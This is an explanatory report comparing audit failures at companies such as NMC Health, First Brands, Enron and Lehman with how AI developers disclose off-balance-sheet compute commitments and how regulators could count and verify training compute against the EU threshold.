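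NMC's administrators alleged that EY had failed to examine the company's general ledger, according to Accountancy Age's *EY faces £2bn lawsuit over "extremely serious" audit failings at NMC Health* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EY Accused of Negligence at £2 Billion Trial Over NMC Health* (2025) reports that they also claimed EY kept auditing even though it suspected that managers were withholding documents and lying about why they couldn't provide access. EY denied negligence and argued that NMC's senior staff had manipulated the accounts and hidden the fraud from EY, according to Insurance Journal's *EY Negligently Missed Huge Fraud at Collapsed Hospital Operator* (2025).

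EY's defence doesn't fully answer the complaint about access. An auditor knows when managers have refused to hand over a ledger, even if they have also hidden loans. An auditor who can't obtain the main record of a company's transactions can qualify the opinion or decline to give one. If the administrators were right, EY had a reason to do one or the other without knowing about the loans.

No court has decided whether EY was liable over its audits of NMC Health. The trial ended in October 2025, and the administrators withdrew their claim in January 2026, before the judge ruled. EY paid more than £100 million without admitting liability, according to City AM's *EY coughs up over £100m to settle NMC Health court conflict*. The UK accounting regulator had found "extremely serious" failings in the audits, but that description became public through claims made in court.

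First Brands, an American maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. Much of its borrowing took the form of factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid customer invoices to a financier for immediate cash, such as $970,000 for a $1 million invoice. If the financier bears the risk that the customer won't pay, this is a real sale and creates no debt. If the company must make up any shortfall, the deal works like a loan. If the invoice is fake, no customer will ever pay, so the money is borrowed from the start, even if the contract describes it as a sale.

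Court filings cited in Global Trade Review's *First Brands faces investigation into double financing of receivables, inventory* set out what the group owed:

| Type of obligation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt on the balance sheet | $6.1 billion |
| Off-balance-sheet financing | $2.3 billion |
| Factoring | $2.3 billion |
| Supply chain finance, in which a financier pays the company's suppliers early and the company repays it later | $0.8 billion |
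| Total | $11.5 billion |

Only a little more than half of First Brands' debt was on its balance sheet. The off-balance-sheet financing was held in special purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that a company sets up for particular deals, according to Transport Topics' *First Brands Probes Billions of Off-Balance Sheet Financing*. Lenders who had lost confidence in the company's accounts were the first to act. SFNet's *Lender Clash Over First Brands Collateral Spotlights Off-Balance Sheet Risks* (2025) reports that restructuring advisers then discovered more than $3 billion of liabilities from invoice and supply chain financing, on top of the loans already known. Raistone, one of the financiers, asked the court to appoint an examiner to look for $2.3 billion that it said had "simply vanished".

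The examiner's first report, from April 2026, describes widespread fraud against First Brands' financiers. The company raised money by sending them spreadsheets with falsified invoice data, according to Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes "critical" to First Brands alleged fraud*. Investigators have also been looking into whether the company sold some invoices more than once.

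An auditor would need different evidence to detect each of these practices. An auditor can expose a fake invoice by asking the customer whether it owes the money. But if the company has sold a genuine $1 million invoice to two financiers, the customer will truthfully confirm the debt, and each financier will truthfully confirm that it bought the invoice. To detect the double sale, the auditor has to get lists of the invoices both financiers bought and notice that the same one appears on each.

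It is still unclear what the company's auditor, BDO, knew. The examiner reported that First Brands had chosen its auditor so that it could "do what we want" and had paid bonuses to staff who made adjustments that inflated its profit margins, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026). He has not yet decided whether the audits met professional standards. According to Accounting Today's *First Brands creditor sues auditor BDO over missed red flags*, BDO says they did and objects that the examiner relied on hearsay from people involved in the fraud, without interviewing BDO's staff or reviewing its files.

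In the lawsuit, funds managed by the investment firm Black Diamond allege that BDO missed numerous warning signs. These include extensive factoring and transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars to the personal trust of the founder, Patrick James, according to Bloomberg Tax's *First Brands Creditor Sues Auditor BDO Over Missed Red Flags* (2026). Federal prosecutors have accused James of fraud. The case resembles NMC's if First Brands kept the factoring out of the records it gave BDO, but is more like Enron's and Lehman Brothers' if BDO could see the factoring and failed to question it.

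### Arrangements the auditor accepted: Enron and Lehman Brothers

Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, moved debts and losses into partnerships and other separate entities. Under the US accounting rules of the time, a company could keep such an entity off its balance sheet if an outside investor controlled it and had supplied at least 3% of its capital. Neal Batson, the court-appointed examiner, concluded that Enron had used dozens of these entities to hide billions of dollars of debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*.

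The best known of Enron's off-the-books partnerships were the LJM partnerships, run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Enron sold assets to LJM to get them off its books, but in five of seven such deals it later bought them back, sometimes within months. LJM also promised to compensate Enron if some of Enron's investments lost value. It planned to pay largely with Enron shares, so the protection weakened as Enron's share price fell. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, a committee of Enron's board found that such transactions had overstated profits by almost $1 billion in about a year.

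Enron also borrowed through prepaid trades, which looked like ordinary sales of oil or gas. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a bank sets up an entity that pays Enron $100 million today for gas to be delivered in a year. The entity agrees to pass the gas on to the bank, and Enron agrees to buy it back from the bank for $107 million. The gas would end up back with Enron, so nobody needs to deliver any. Overall, the bank pays Enron $100 million now and gets back $107 million in a year, which is a loan at 7% interest.

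By recording these deals as trades, Enron reported less debt and more cash from its normal business. Investigators for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee concluded that Enron wanted to improve its credit rating and support its share price. In the *3rd Examiners Report On Enron Bankruptcy Appendix D*, the examiner calculated that, for one set of financings worth about $5.9 billion, Enron had understated its debt by about $1.9 billion at the end of 2000 and $2.7 billion in June 2001.

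Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew much more about these arrangements than Deloitte knew about Bonlat. It had briefed Enron's board on accounting practices it considered high-risk, but still approved the accounts. In 2001, Enron vice-president Sherron Watkins warned the company's chairman about the transactions in an anonymous letter and proposed that independent auditors re-examine them. Enron had one of its regular law firms, Vinson & Elkins, review her concerns. The firm agreed with Enron at the start not to second-guess Andersen's accounting advice, the main thing Watkins had questioned.

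The investment bank Lehman Brothers used a simpler technique shortly before its collapse in September 2008. Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos, selling securities and promising to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. In a "Repo 105", Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received. According to the bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, whose findings Institutional Investor reproduced, accounting rules then allowed Lehman to record the deal as a sale.

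Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman could "sell" securities and use the cash to repay other debts, and so report fewer assets and smaller debts. After the quarter ended, it borrowed again to buy the securities back. Suppose a bank has $350 billion of assets and $25 billion of its own capital, so its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 14. If it removes $50 billion of assets for a few days around the reporting date, it can report a leverage of 12, even though it has promised to buy them all back.

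Lehman removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008. A legal opinion from the law firm Linklaters supported the treatment, according to ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*. But Lehman's global financial controller confirmed that the transactions' only purpose was to shrink the balance sheet and that "there was no substance to the transactions", according to CNN Money (2010). Lehman did not tell investors, regulators, rating agencies or its own board about the transactions.

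On 12 June 2008 a Lehman executive, Matthew Lee, told the bank's auditor, Ernst & Young (now EY), about the $50 billion. The auditors met the audit committee of Lehman's board the next day and didn't mention his warning, according to the examiner's text reproduced in *Not again* (2010). The firm responded to the examiner's criticism by saying that its last full audit covered the year to November 2007 and that those accounts had been fairly presented under US accounting rules, according to Accountancy Age's *E&Y "negligent" in Lehman audits, report claims*.

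Valukas objected mainly to the secrecy. According to Compliance Week, he accepted that the business decisions behind Lehman's crisis may have been permissible, but found that the failure to disclose their effects supported credible legal claims against the company's chief executive and three finance chiefs. He also saw grounds for a claim against Ernst & Young, because it had not challenged the inadequate disclosures. Following the rule for an individual transaction was therefore not enough to make the accounts fair as a whole.

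An AI developer could similarly try to stay under the EU's compute threshold by designing part of its training to resemble an evaluation. An auditor who read every log could still have to decide whether to classify that part as evaluation.

### Can audits find hidden debt?

To judge whether scandals like these show that audits cannot find hidden debt, it helps to consider what an outsider would have told each auditor if asked directly.

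| Company | What direct evidence would have shown | What the auditor did |
|---|---|---|
| Parmalat | Bank of America had no such account | Grant Thornton relied on a forged letter; Deloitte apparently never asked how it had checked the cash |
| Wirecard | The two banks had no such accounts | EY accepted the balances for years and exposed them in 2020 |
| NMC Health | Lenders held loan contracts and guarantees missing from the accounts | EY allegedly continued without full access to the books, but denied negligence |
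| First Brands | Financiers had bought billions of dollars of invoices, some of them false | Unresolved; BDO says its audits met the standards |
| Enron | Each bank had genuine contracts with Enron | Andersen accepted the accounting |
| Lehman Brothers | The buyers held securities that Lehman had promised to buy back | Ernst & Young knew about the deals and did not challenge them |

Auditors could have uncovered the frauds at Parmalat and Wirecard at any time by checking properly with the banks. They knew which institution supposedly held the money, and replies from the banks eventually exposed both frauds within days. The auditors failed to use this method properly, or perhaps, at Parmalat's subsidiary Bonlat, did not want to.

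The claim is more convincing for NMC and First Brands. Their lenders had the missing information, but a company that has kept a loan out of its books is unlikely to tell its auditor who the lender is. An auditor who asked every bank that already deals with the company about guarantees would find some of these debts, and one with a complete register of loans would find more. At First Brands, the auditor would also have had to compare the financiers' answers with each other and with customers' answers.

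More evidence from banks would have made little difference at Enron or Lehman. If asked about one leg of an Enron prepaid trade, a bank could truthfully have confirmed a contract to buy gas. The auditor had to put all the contracts together to see that they amounted to a loan. Lehman's auditor already knew what the transactions did. Both auditors needed to object to what they had seen, and a client can penalize an auditor for objecting.

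Ferrarini and Giudici write that Andersen as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron, which brought in only about 1% of the firm's revenue. But Enron was the main client of David Duncan, the partner in charge of its audit, and his own income depended on keeping it. They also argue that Italian auditors had little to fear from the courts. Italy's liability rules were stricter than those in the United States, but they found only six cases on auditors' liability in the country's law journals.

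These six companies can't be used to estimate how often audits fail, since they are famous for audit failures. Even in this group, auditors helped expose two of the frauds, when they refused to sign Parmalat's half-year accounts and when EY heard from Wirecard's banks. Fear of an audit may also have kept other companies from hiding debts.

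## AI computing commitments that are disclosed but not on the balance sheet

A contract for a data centre that is still under construction is usually an unrecognised commitment, which binds the company but stays off the balance sheet for now under accounting rules. Unlike NMC Health's hidden loans, it is normally described in the explanatory notes to the accounts. By 2026 the largest technology companies had more than a trillion dollars of such commitments. Most are for data centres and chips, so the notes give regulators some idea of how much compute developers will have in later years.

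### Why a signed lease is not yet a debt

A developer that leases an unfinished data centre has not yet received anything and does not yet owe rent. A commentary in the National Law Review explains that, under US accounting rules, a company may not have to record a liability until a lease commences or a supplier delivers the equipment. A lease commences when the landlord makes the building available for use, which can be years after signing.

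Suppose a developer signs a ten-year lease in January 2026 for a data centre that will open in January 2028. The rent is $100 million a year, due at the end of each year, and the developer could borrow at 6%.

| Date | Event | Lease liability on the balance sheet | Leases not yet commenced, in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Both sides sign | $0 | $1,000 million |
| December 2027 | Builders finish the site | $0 | $1,000 million |
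| January 2028 | The landlord hands over the building | $736 million | $0 |
| December 2028 | The developer pays its first rent | $680 million | $0 |

The liability starts at $736 million rather than $1 billion because accountants discount later payments. At 6%, ten annual payments of $100 million have a present value of $100 million × (1 − 1.06^−10) / 0.06 = $736 million. The developer also records an asset of about the same size for its right to use the building. During 2028, interest adds $44 million to the liability and the rent payment removes $100 million. The developer had been bound to pay the full $1 billion since January 2026, but for two years the commitment appeared only in the notes.

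Cloud contracts can be take-or-pay, meaning the customer must pay for a minimum amount of computing whether or not it uses it. A developer that commits to $10 billion a year and uses only $7 billion still owes the other $3 billion. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), Anthropic has such terms with Google and similar ones with Amazon. The customer records no liability when it signs, and records the cost year by year as the provider supplies the service.

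A contract generally counts as a lease if the customer controls specific machines, and as a purchase of services if the customer buys computing from the provider's general pool. A lease appears on the customer's balance sheet once it commences, but the future years of a service contract may never appear there, even if both contracts provide the same number of chip-hours.

### Vehicles that borrow for the tenant

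A company that shares ownership of a data centre with investors can keep part of its obligation off its balance sheet even after the centre opens. Suppose a new entity borrows $20 billion to build a campus for a tenant that owns 20% of the entity but does not control it. The entity's debt stays off the tenant's balance sheet. The tenant signs a four-year lease at $2 billion a year, with options to renew. Unless it is reasonably certain to renew, it records only the present value of the first four years' payments, about $6.9 billion, when the lease starts.

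Four years of rent would not repay the lenders, so the tenant also gives a residual-value guarantee that the campus will be worth at least $16 billion if the tenant leaves. If the campus is then worth $10 billion, the tenant pays the missing $6 billion. But the tenant adds to its recorded liability only what it will probably have to pay under the guarantee, which may be nothing. In the worst case, the campus is worthless and the tenant pays $8 billion in rent and $16 billion under the guarantee, more than three times the liability it first recorded.

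Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana has a similar structure. Singh's *How AI data centre spending is creating hidden debt for tech giants* describes a joint venture between Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Meta owns a minority stake in the operating company and leases the facility, which gives it computing capacity without immediately recording the full commitment as debt. The agreement protects the investors if Meta no longer needs the project and the lease ends. The partners valued the project at $27 billion in 2025, but Meta has since said it expects total investment to exceed $50 billion. Meta's ownership share is irrelevant to a regulator counting compute, because Meta leases the whole facility.

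Broadcom, the chip supplier, rather than Anthropic, provides the guarantee behind Anthropic's chip leases. In a $63 billion deal described in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion.

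According to the research organisation Epoch AI, lenders want this support because Anthropic has no long record of stable cash flows. A long lease sets how much Anthropic must pay and when, but lenders still have to judge whether it will. The details can be hard to piece together. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, reports that information on another such vehicle, with about $35 billion of debt, was spread across four other companies' filings.

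### What the trillion-dollar totals count

Nikkei Asia estimated in July 2026 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, compared with about $1.35 trillion of debt on their balance sheets. Singh reports that the commitments had grown eightfold in about four years. Much of the total is for leases on data centres that have not opened and orders for chips and servers that have not arrived. Meta had the largest share, about $420 billion. Oracle had $273.3 billion at the end of May, more than 30 times as much as four years earlier.

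The Wall Street Journal's total is roughly $3 trillion for nine companies. According to the National Law Review, it also consists of leases and purchase commitments that are not yet on balance sheets. The two totals don't contradict each other, because the Journal included more companies, and companies differ in what they call a purchase commitment. Both totals are hard to compare with ordinary debt because companies can cancel some of the contracts, and others run for decades. At 6% interest, $100 million due in 15 years is worth $42 million today.

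Adding up commitments is an even worse way to measure compute, because it can count the same chips twice. Oracle leases data centres from outside operators for its Stargate project with OpenAI. If OpenAI commits to pay Oracle and Oracle commits to pay the landlord, both commitments are real, but they pay for the same chips. The overlap may be large, since OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly half of the $2 trillion in orders that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have yet to fulfil, according to The Decoder.

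### Reconciling the figures for Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The table of contractual obligations was blank (National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026), and Anthropic did not fill it in until 2 November.

By then, journalists had produced several totals of their own. CNA carried a Reuters report on a confidential draft, and the blogger thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) repeats Fortune's count, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) discusses MarketWatch's estimate. The latest total comes from an amendment of 10 November, which EconoTimes covers in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments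 Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Total | Who compiled it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal | Cloud agreements only |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters | Deals with six partners in the confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of reserved capacity |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch | Firm commitments and potential spending together |
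| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Leases and purchase commitments |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

The amounts in the Reuters report add up to its total. Anthropic planned to spend $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft and $161.2 billion on equipment leases related to Broadcom. Adding up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD gives $518.2 billion. The first four amounts make up 80% of that, which matches the share that Reuters describes as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic could cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice.

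New and larger deals explain part of the rise to $895.4 billion. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives higher amounts for Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, whose AI unit is the former xAI, and adds two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. These changes bring the total for named suppliers to about $664 billion. If Anthropic's total includes these deals in full, the remaining $230 billion or so must come from other contracts, probably including long building leases.

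According to Infobae, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's own $895.4 billion total depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, which leaves about $682 billion. The total also excludes $150–175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, according to the National Law Review. The November filing therefore supports any figure from about $680 billion to $1.07 trillion, depending on which of these amounts are counted.

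### The comparison with Enron

Some critics say technology companies are repeating what Enron did when it used separate entities to hide debt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, calls their approach the same accounting trick, although she accepts that it is legal. According to Singh, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, have called the approach "shadow borrowing".

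Gil Luria, an analyst whom Stanciuc quotes, objects that Enron's crime was hiding its vehicles, not having them. The National Law Review commentary adds that the Wall Street Journal could compile its $3 trillion total because companies had reported the commitments in their filings. It still describes some of the concerns as justified, especially those about circular financing, in which a company invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy the investor's products.

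The defenders are right that companies disclosed the $3 trillion of commitments in these totals, since a journalist can't add up contracts that nobody disclosed. For the same reason, the totals can't show whether companies disclosed all their commitments.

Suppliers' filings are only a partial check for omissions. When capefearadvisors traced Anthropic's deals through its suppliers' filings, it found that a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, did not appear in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings, although CoreWeave had announced it in a press release.

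The SEC has started to pay attention to these disclosures. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October 2026 that his main concern was whether companies gave investors accurate information, and that the agency would act when they did not. The law firm Bracewell, in *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026), sees attention shifting from exaggerated claims about AI products to spending and the assumptions behind expected profits. It advises companies to check that they adequately disclose capital commitments and circular deals. Woodcock's remarks create no new duty, and the SEC does not vouch for the numbers in advance. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the agency has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

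### What a compute regulator can learn from the notes

The notes can tell a regulator years in advance which suppliers a developer will depend on. Infobae and UA.News give these amounts and dates for Anthropic's cloud deals:

| Supplier | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Until April 2036 |
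| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | From November 2026 |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Until 2033 |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Until 2034 |

With such a list, a regulator would know whom to ask for usage data. Suppliers' filings can add physical details. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, reported a twenty-year lease to Anthropic for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, according to capefearadvisors. A regulator could check whether the Kentucky campus is on Anthropic's own list of sites.

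The dollar amounts are less useful for estimating compute. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to EconoTimes. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would buy about 28 billion chip-hours, or 3.2 million chips running all year, but at $5 it would buy half as many. Some of the money also pays for buildings and equipment, not chip-hours. The filing does not include a total in gigawatts or the share of each type of chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

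Commitments also don't show what a developer will do with the chips. If reaching the EU's training threshold takes 5.7 million chip-hours, as estimated earlier, those 28 billion chip-hours would be enough to reach it about 5,000 times. The developer could also use them all to answer customers' questions for the year and train nothing. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats compute as a single pool for all its workloads and doesn't disclose how it decides to divide it among training, research and serving customers.

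Many developers also don't publish notes to their financial statements. Anthropic published its commitments because it wanted to sell shares. OpenAI has filed only confidentially for its own share sale, so outsiders must rely largely on press reports and suppliers such as Amazon to learn what it has agreed to buy.

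## What a company's compute records show

Contracts and filings can show how much computing a developer has bought. An auditor needs engineering records to find out what the developer did with it. These records show how many chips ran a job and for how long, how large the model was, and how much data went into it. Developers use the same records to work out whether a model has passed a legal threshold.

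### Two formulas for training compute

A developer can calculate training compute from the model or from the hardware. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain both methods. The first needs only two numbers:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

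The second method uses the hardware records:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The job runs for 28 days, or 2.42 million seconds, on 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. At 40% utilisation, the second formula gives 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (2.42 × 10^6) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The two results agree, and both are just below the EU threshold of 10^25.

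The first formula ignores some work, such as the extra operations that long texts require, but the omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from this formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

An estimate from the hardware formula is only as accurate as the logs it uses. Meta trained this model on 16,384 H100s, but the total compute also depends on how long the chips ran and at what utilisation. Utilisation for language models is typically between 20% and 60%, so 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP could have taken those chips from 45 to 134 days.

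### Why two matching estimates are weak evidence

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them. For 23 models with enough published detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and other research they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. These differences are large for a law that allows an error of 30%, although a developer with complete records should be able to estimate more accurately than outsiders working from published details.

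They propose combining the two estimates by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. But in the annex they recommend the harmonic mean, which is always a little lower when the estimates differ. If one estimate is 0.85 × 10^25 and the other is 1.4 times as high, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 0.992 × 10^25, so the choice of mean determines whether the developer is above the 10^25 threshold.

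The two estimates may also be less independent than they look. Engineers usually measure utilisation by counting the tokens the chips process per second, using the first formula to work out how many operations this requires, and dividing by the peak speed. If the developer puts this utilisation into the second formula, the number of chips, peak speed and time cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens again, so a regulator would be comparing the first estimate with itself. For an independent comparison, utilisation has to come from counters in the chips, which also record work that the first formula leaves out, such as calculations repeated to save memory.

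A chip's peak speed, in operations per second, is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit numbers, and developers may use both on the same chips. If a developer uses the 16-bit speed to estimate the compute for a job that ran in 8-bit, the estimate will be about half what it should be. Erben and colleagues recommend using the higher speed when the records don't distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit work, though this may overstate the total.

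They acknowledge that comparing the estimates can't detect fraudulent reporting. The developer supplies the numbers for both, so if it understates the running time and the number of tokens by a quarter each, the two results still match. They suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation, but a developer near the threshold can benefit from understating its compute by only a few percent. The comparison is more useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a missing log for one phase of training.

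### Where honest estimates diverge

Even with perfect logs, two developers could report different compute totals because they disagree about which work to count toward a model. The European Commission's guidelines settle some of what counts, but researchers have proposed quite different rules.

One disagreement is over whether to count the compute used for experiments and failed runs. Developers test many designs at small scale and sometimes abandon a large run. Erben and colleagues would leave this work out because it adds to general knowledge rather than to the final model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include it. They argue that when developers train several models and keep the one that performs best, the others are still an integral part of that model's development.

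Synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model, raises a similar problem. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate it if other models could use the same material, just as nobody counts the effort behind a human-written book. They acknowledge that the AI Act's introductory text lists synthetic data among the activities that improve a model, which suggests that the compute should count. The amount of compute in question grows with the number of answers the developer generates and discards.

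In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that went well. Generating the attempts is inference, which takes about two operations per parameter and token. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training on the best ones takes 6 × 10^22, so a developer that counted only the training step would report less than a quarter of the total. The difference was even greater for AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, which used about 540 times as much compute to generate each move as to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count such attempts because they depend on the model being trained and are much less useful for any other model.

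Compute is harder to count when a developer reuses models. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the total could be 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, because the combined model may be little more capable than its parts. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way and say regulators should reconsider this approach if that happens.

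The choice of rules can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. The table applies three sets of rules to an invented project.

| Activity | Compute used (10^24 FLOP) | Erben and colleagues | Commission guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 6.0 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning, including the attempts | 1.2 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
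| Writing private synthetic data that other models could use | 1.0 | Excluded | Counts | Counts |
| Abandoned research runs | 1.5 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Training a larger "teacher" model for the new model to learn from | 2.0 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Total | 11.7 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 11.7 |

Only the last column exceeds 10 × 10^24, the EU threshold, though all three totals come from the same accurate log.

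### Seven principles for counting

The broad count in the last column follows from the first of seven principles that Casper and colleagues propose:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of a project.
2. Leave out open models and data that the developer got for free from others.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
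5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and counting standards regularly.

Casper and colleagues mainly worry that developers will move work into whatever category doesn't count. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They say that the model learned partly from a more powerful one, DeepSeek-R1, and that the reported figure did not include the cost of training R1.

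The exemption for open resources could create the same problem. A developer might publish a half-finished model, download it again and treat it as exempt. One proposed fix is for regulators to count anything the developer itself released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

The third principle requires separating safety work from capabilities work, which is hard to do, and Erben and colleagues advise against any such exemption. Using two thresholds, one for compute and one for spending, is easier to defend. Generating text with a model takes a lot of compute but little money, while having people write it takes money and no compute. A developer that switched methods to stay under one threshold could therefore cross the other. New York's abandoned draft covered only models that passed both thresholds, so staying under either one would have been enough to avoid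 coverage.

A broad count leaves a developer fewer ways to lower its reported compute, but it makes the records harder to keep. If an abandoned experiment taught the developer something that it used in three later models, it isn't obvious which model the experiment's compute should count toward. The narrow count avoids this question but relies more on how the developer labels its jobs. Hardware records show that chips were busy, but if counted and uncounted work ran on the same chips at once, an auditor can't use those records to tell the two apart and has to trust the job names in the log.

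### Accounting for every chip-hour

A training compute figure covers only one model, so it can be accurate even if the company secretly trains another. To rule this out, an auditor has to check all the company's chips, including those it says it used for other work.

Compute accounting means showing that declared workloads and idle time account for all of a company's chip-hours. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe it in three steps. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, someone verifies the registry, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They call the last step non-trivial for most ways of classifying chip activity.

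An auditor of compute has an advantage over a financial auditor because chips have a fixed capacity, whereas a ledger has no natural total. For example, 1,000 chips supply 24,000 chip-hours in a day. If the company's log accounts for only 20,000, the auditor can see that 4,000 are missing without knowing what the chips were doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been peer reviewed, divides verification into four checks. It deals with agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, but the checks work the same way for a company and its regulator.

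1. **The declared work is as claimed.** If the log describes a job as answering customers' questions, the auditor needs evidence that the chips did that, for example by repeating part of the job.
2. **The declared work meets the rule.** An honest log can describe a violation, such as a model that the company released without a required test.
3. **Known clusters do no undeclared work.** The logged jobs and idle time have to add up to the capacity of the chips.
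4. **No clusters are hidden.** The chips that the auditor knows about have to be all the chips the company uses.

The first check tests accuracy, and the last two test completeness. A false label is a problem for the first check, but whether it is a problem for the second is debatable.

All four checks have to work. Suppose the first three would each expose a violation 90% of the time, but the search for hidden clusters would succeed only 20% of the time. A company that wanted to cheat would use a hidden cluster, so the whole system would have about a 20% chance of catching it. Regulators would gain little by improving the other three checks. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a company splits a violation between a hidden cluster and an unlogged job, keeping each part small enough to escape notice. They suggest designing each check to catch smaller amounts, such as half of what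 would break the rule.

The checks cover only large-scale use, defined as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. An auditor can't expect to account for every hour of every chip, so a small job could fall within the margin of error.

### A company with 7 million missing chip-hours

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips. Over 30 days they supply 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours. The developer's log covers 65 million of them, including idle time, so 7 million are missing from the log.

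If each chip ran at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 40% of its peak speed, the missing chip-hours would amount to 7 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A log that accounts for 90% of the company's compute could therefore still omit an entire training run at the EU threshold.

The result depends on how efficiently the chips could have worked during the missing hours, which the auditor doesn't know.

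| Assumed utilisation | Compute in 7 million chip-hours | Missing hours that could hide 10^25 FLOP | Share of the company's 72 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 13.9 million | 19% |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.6 million | 6% |

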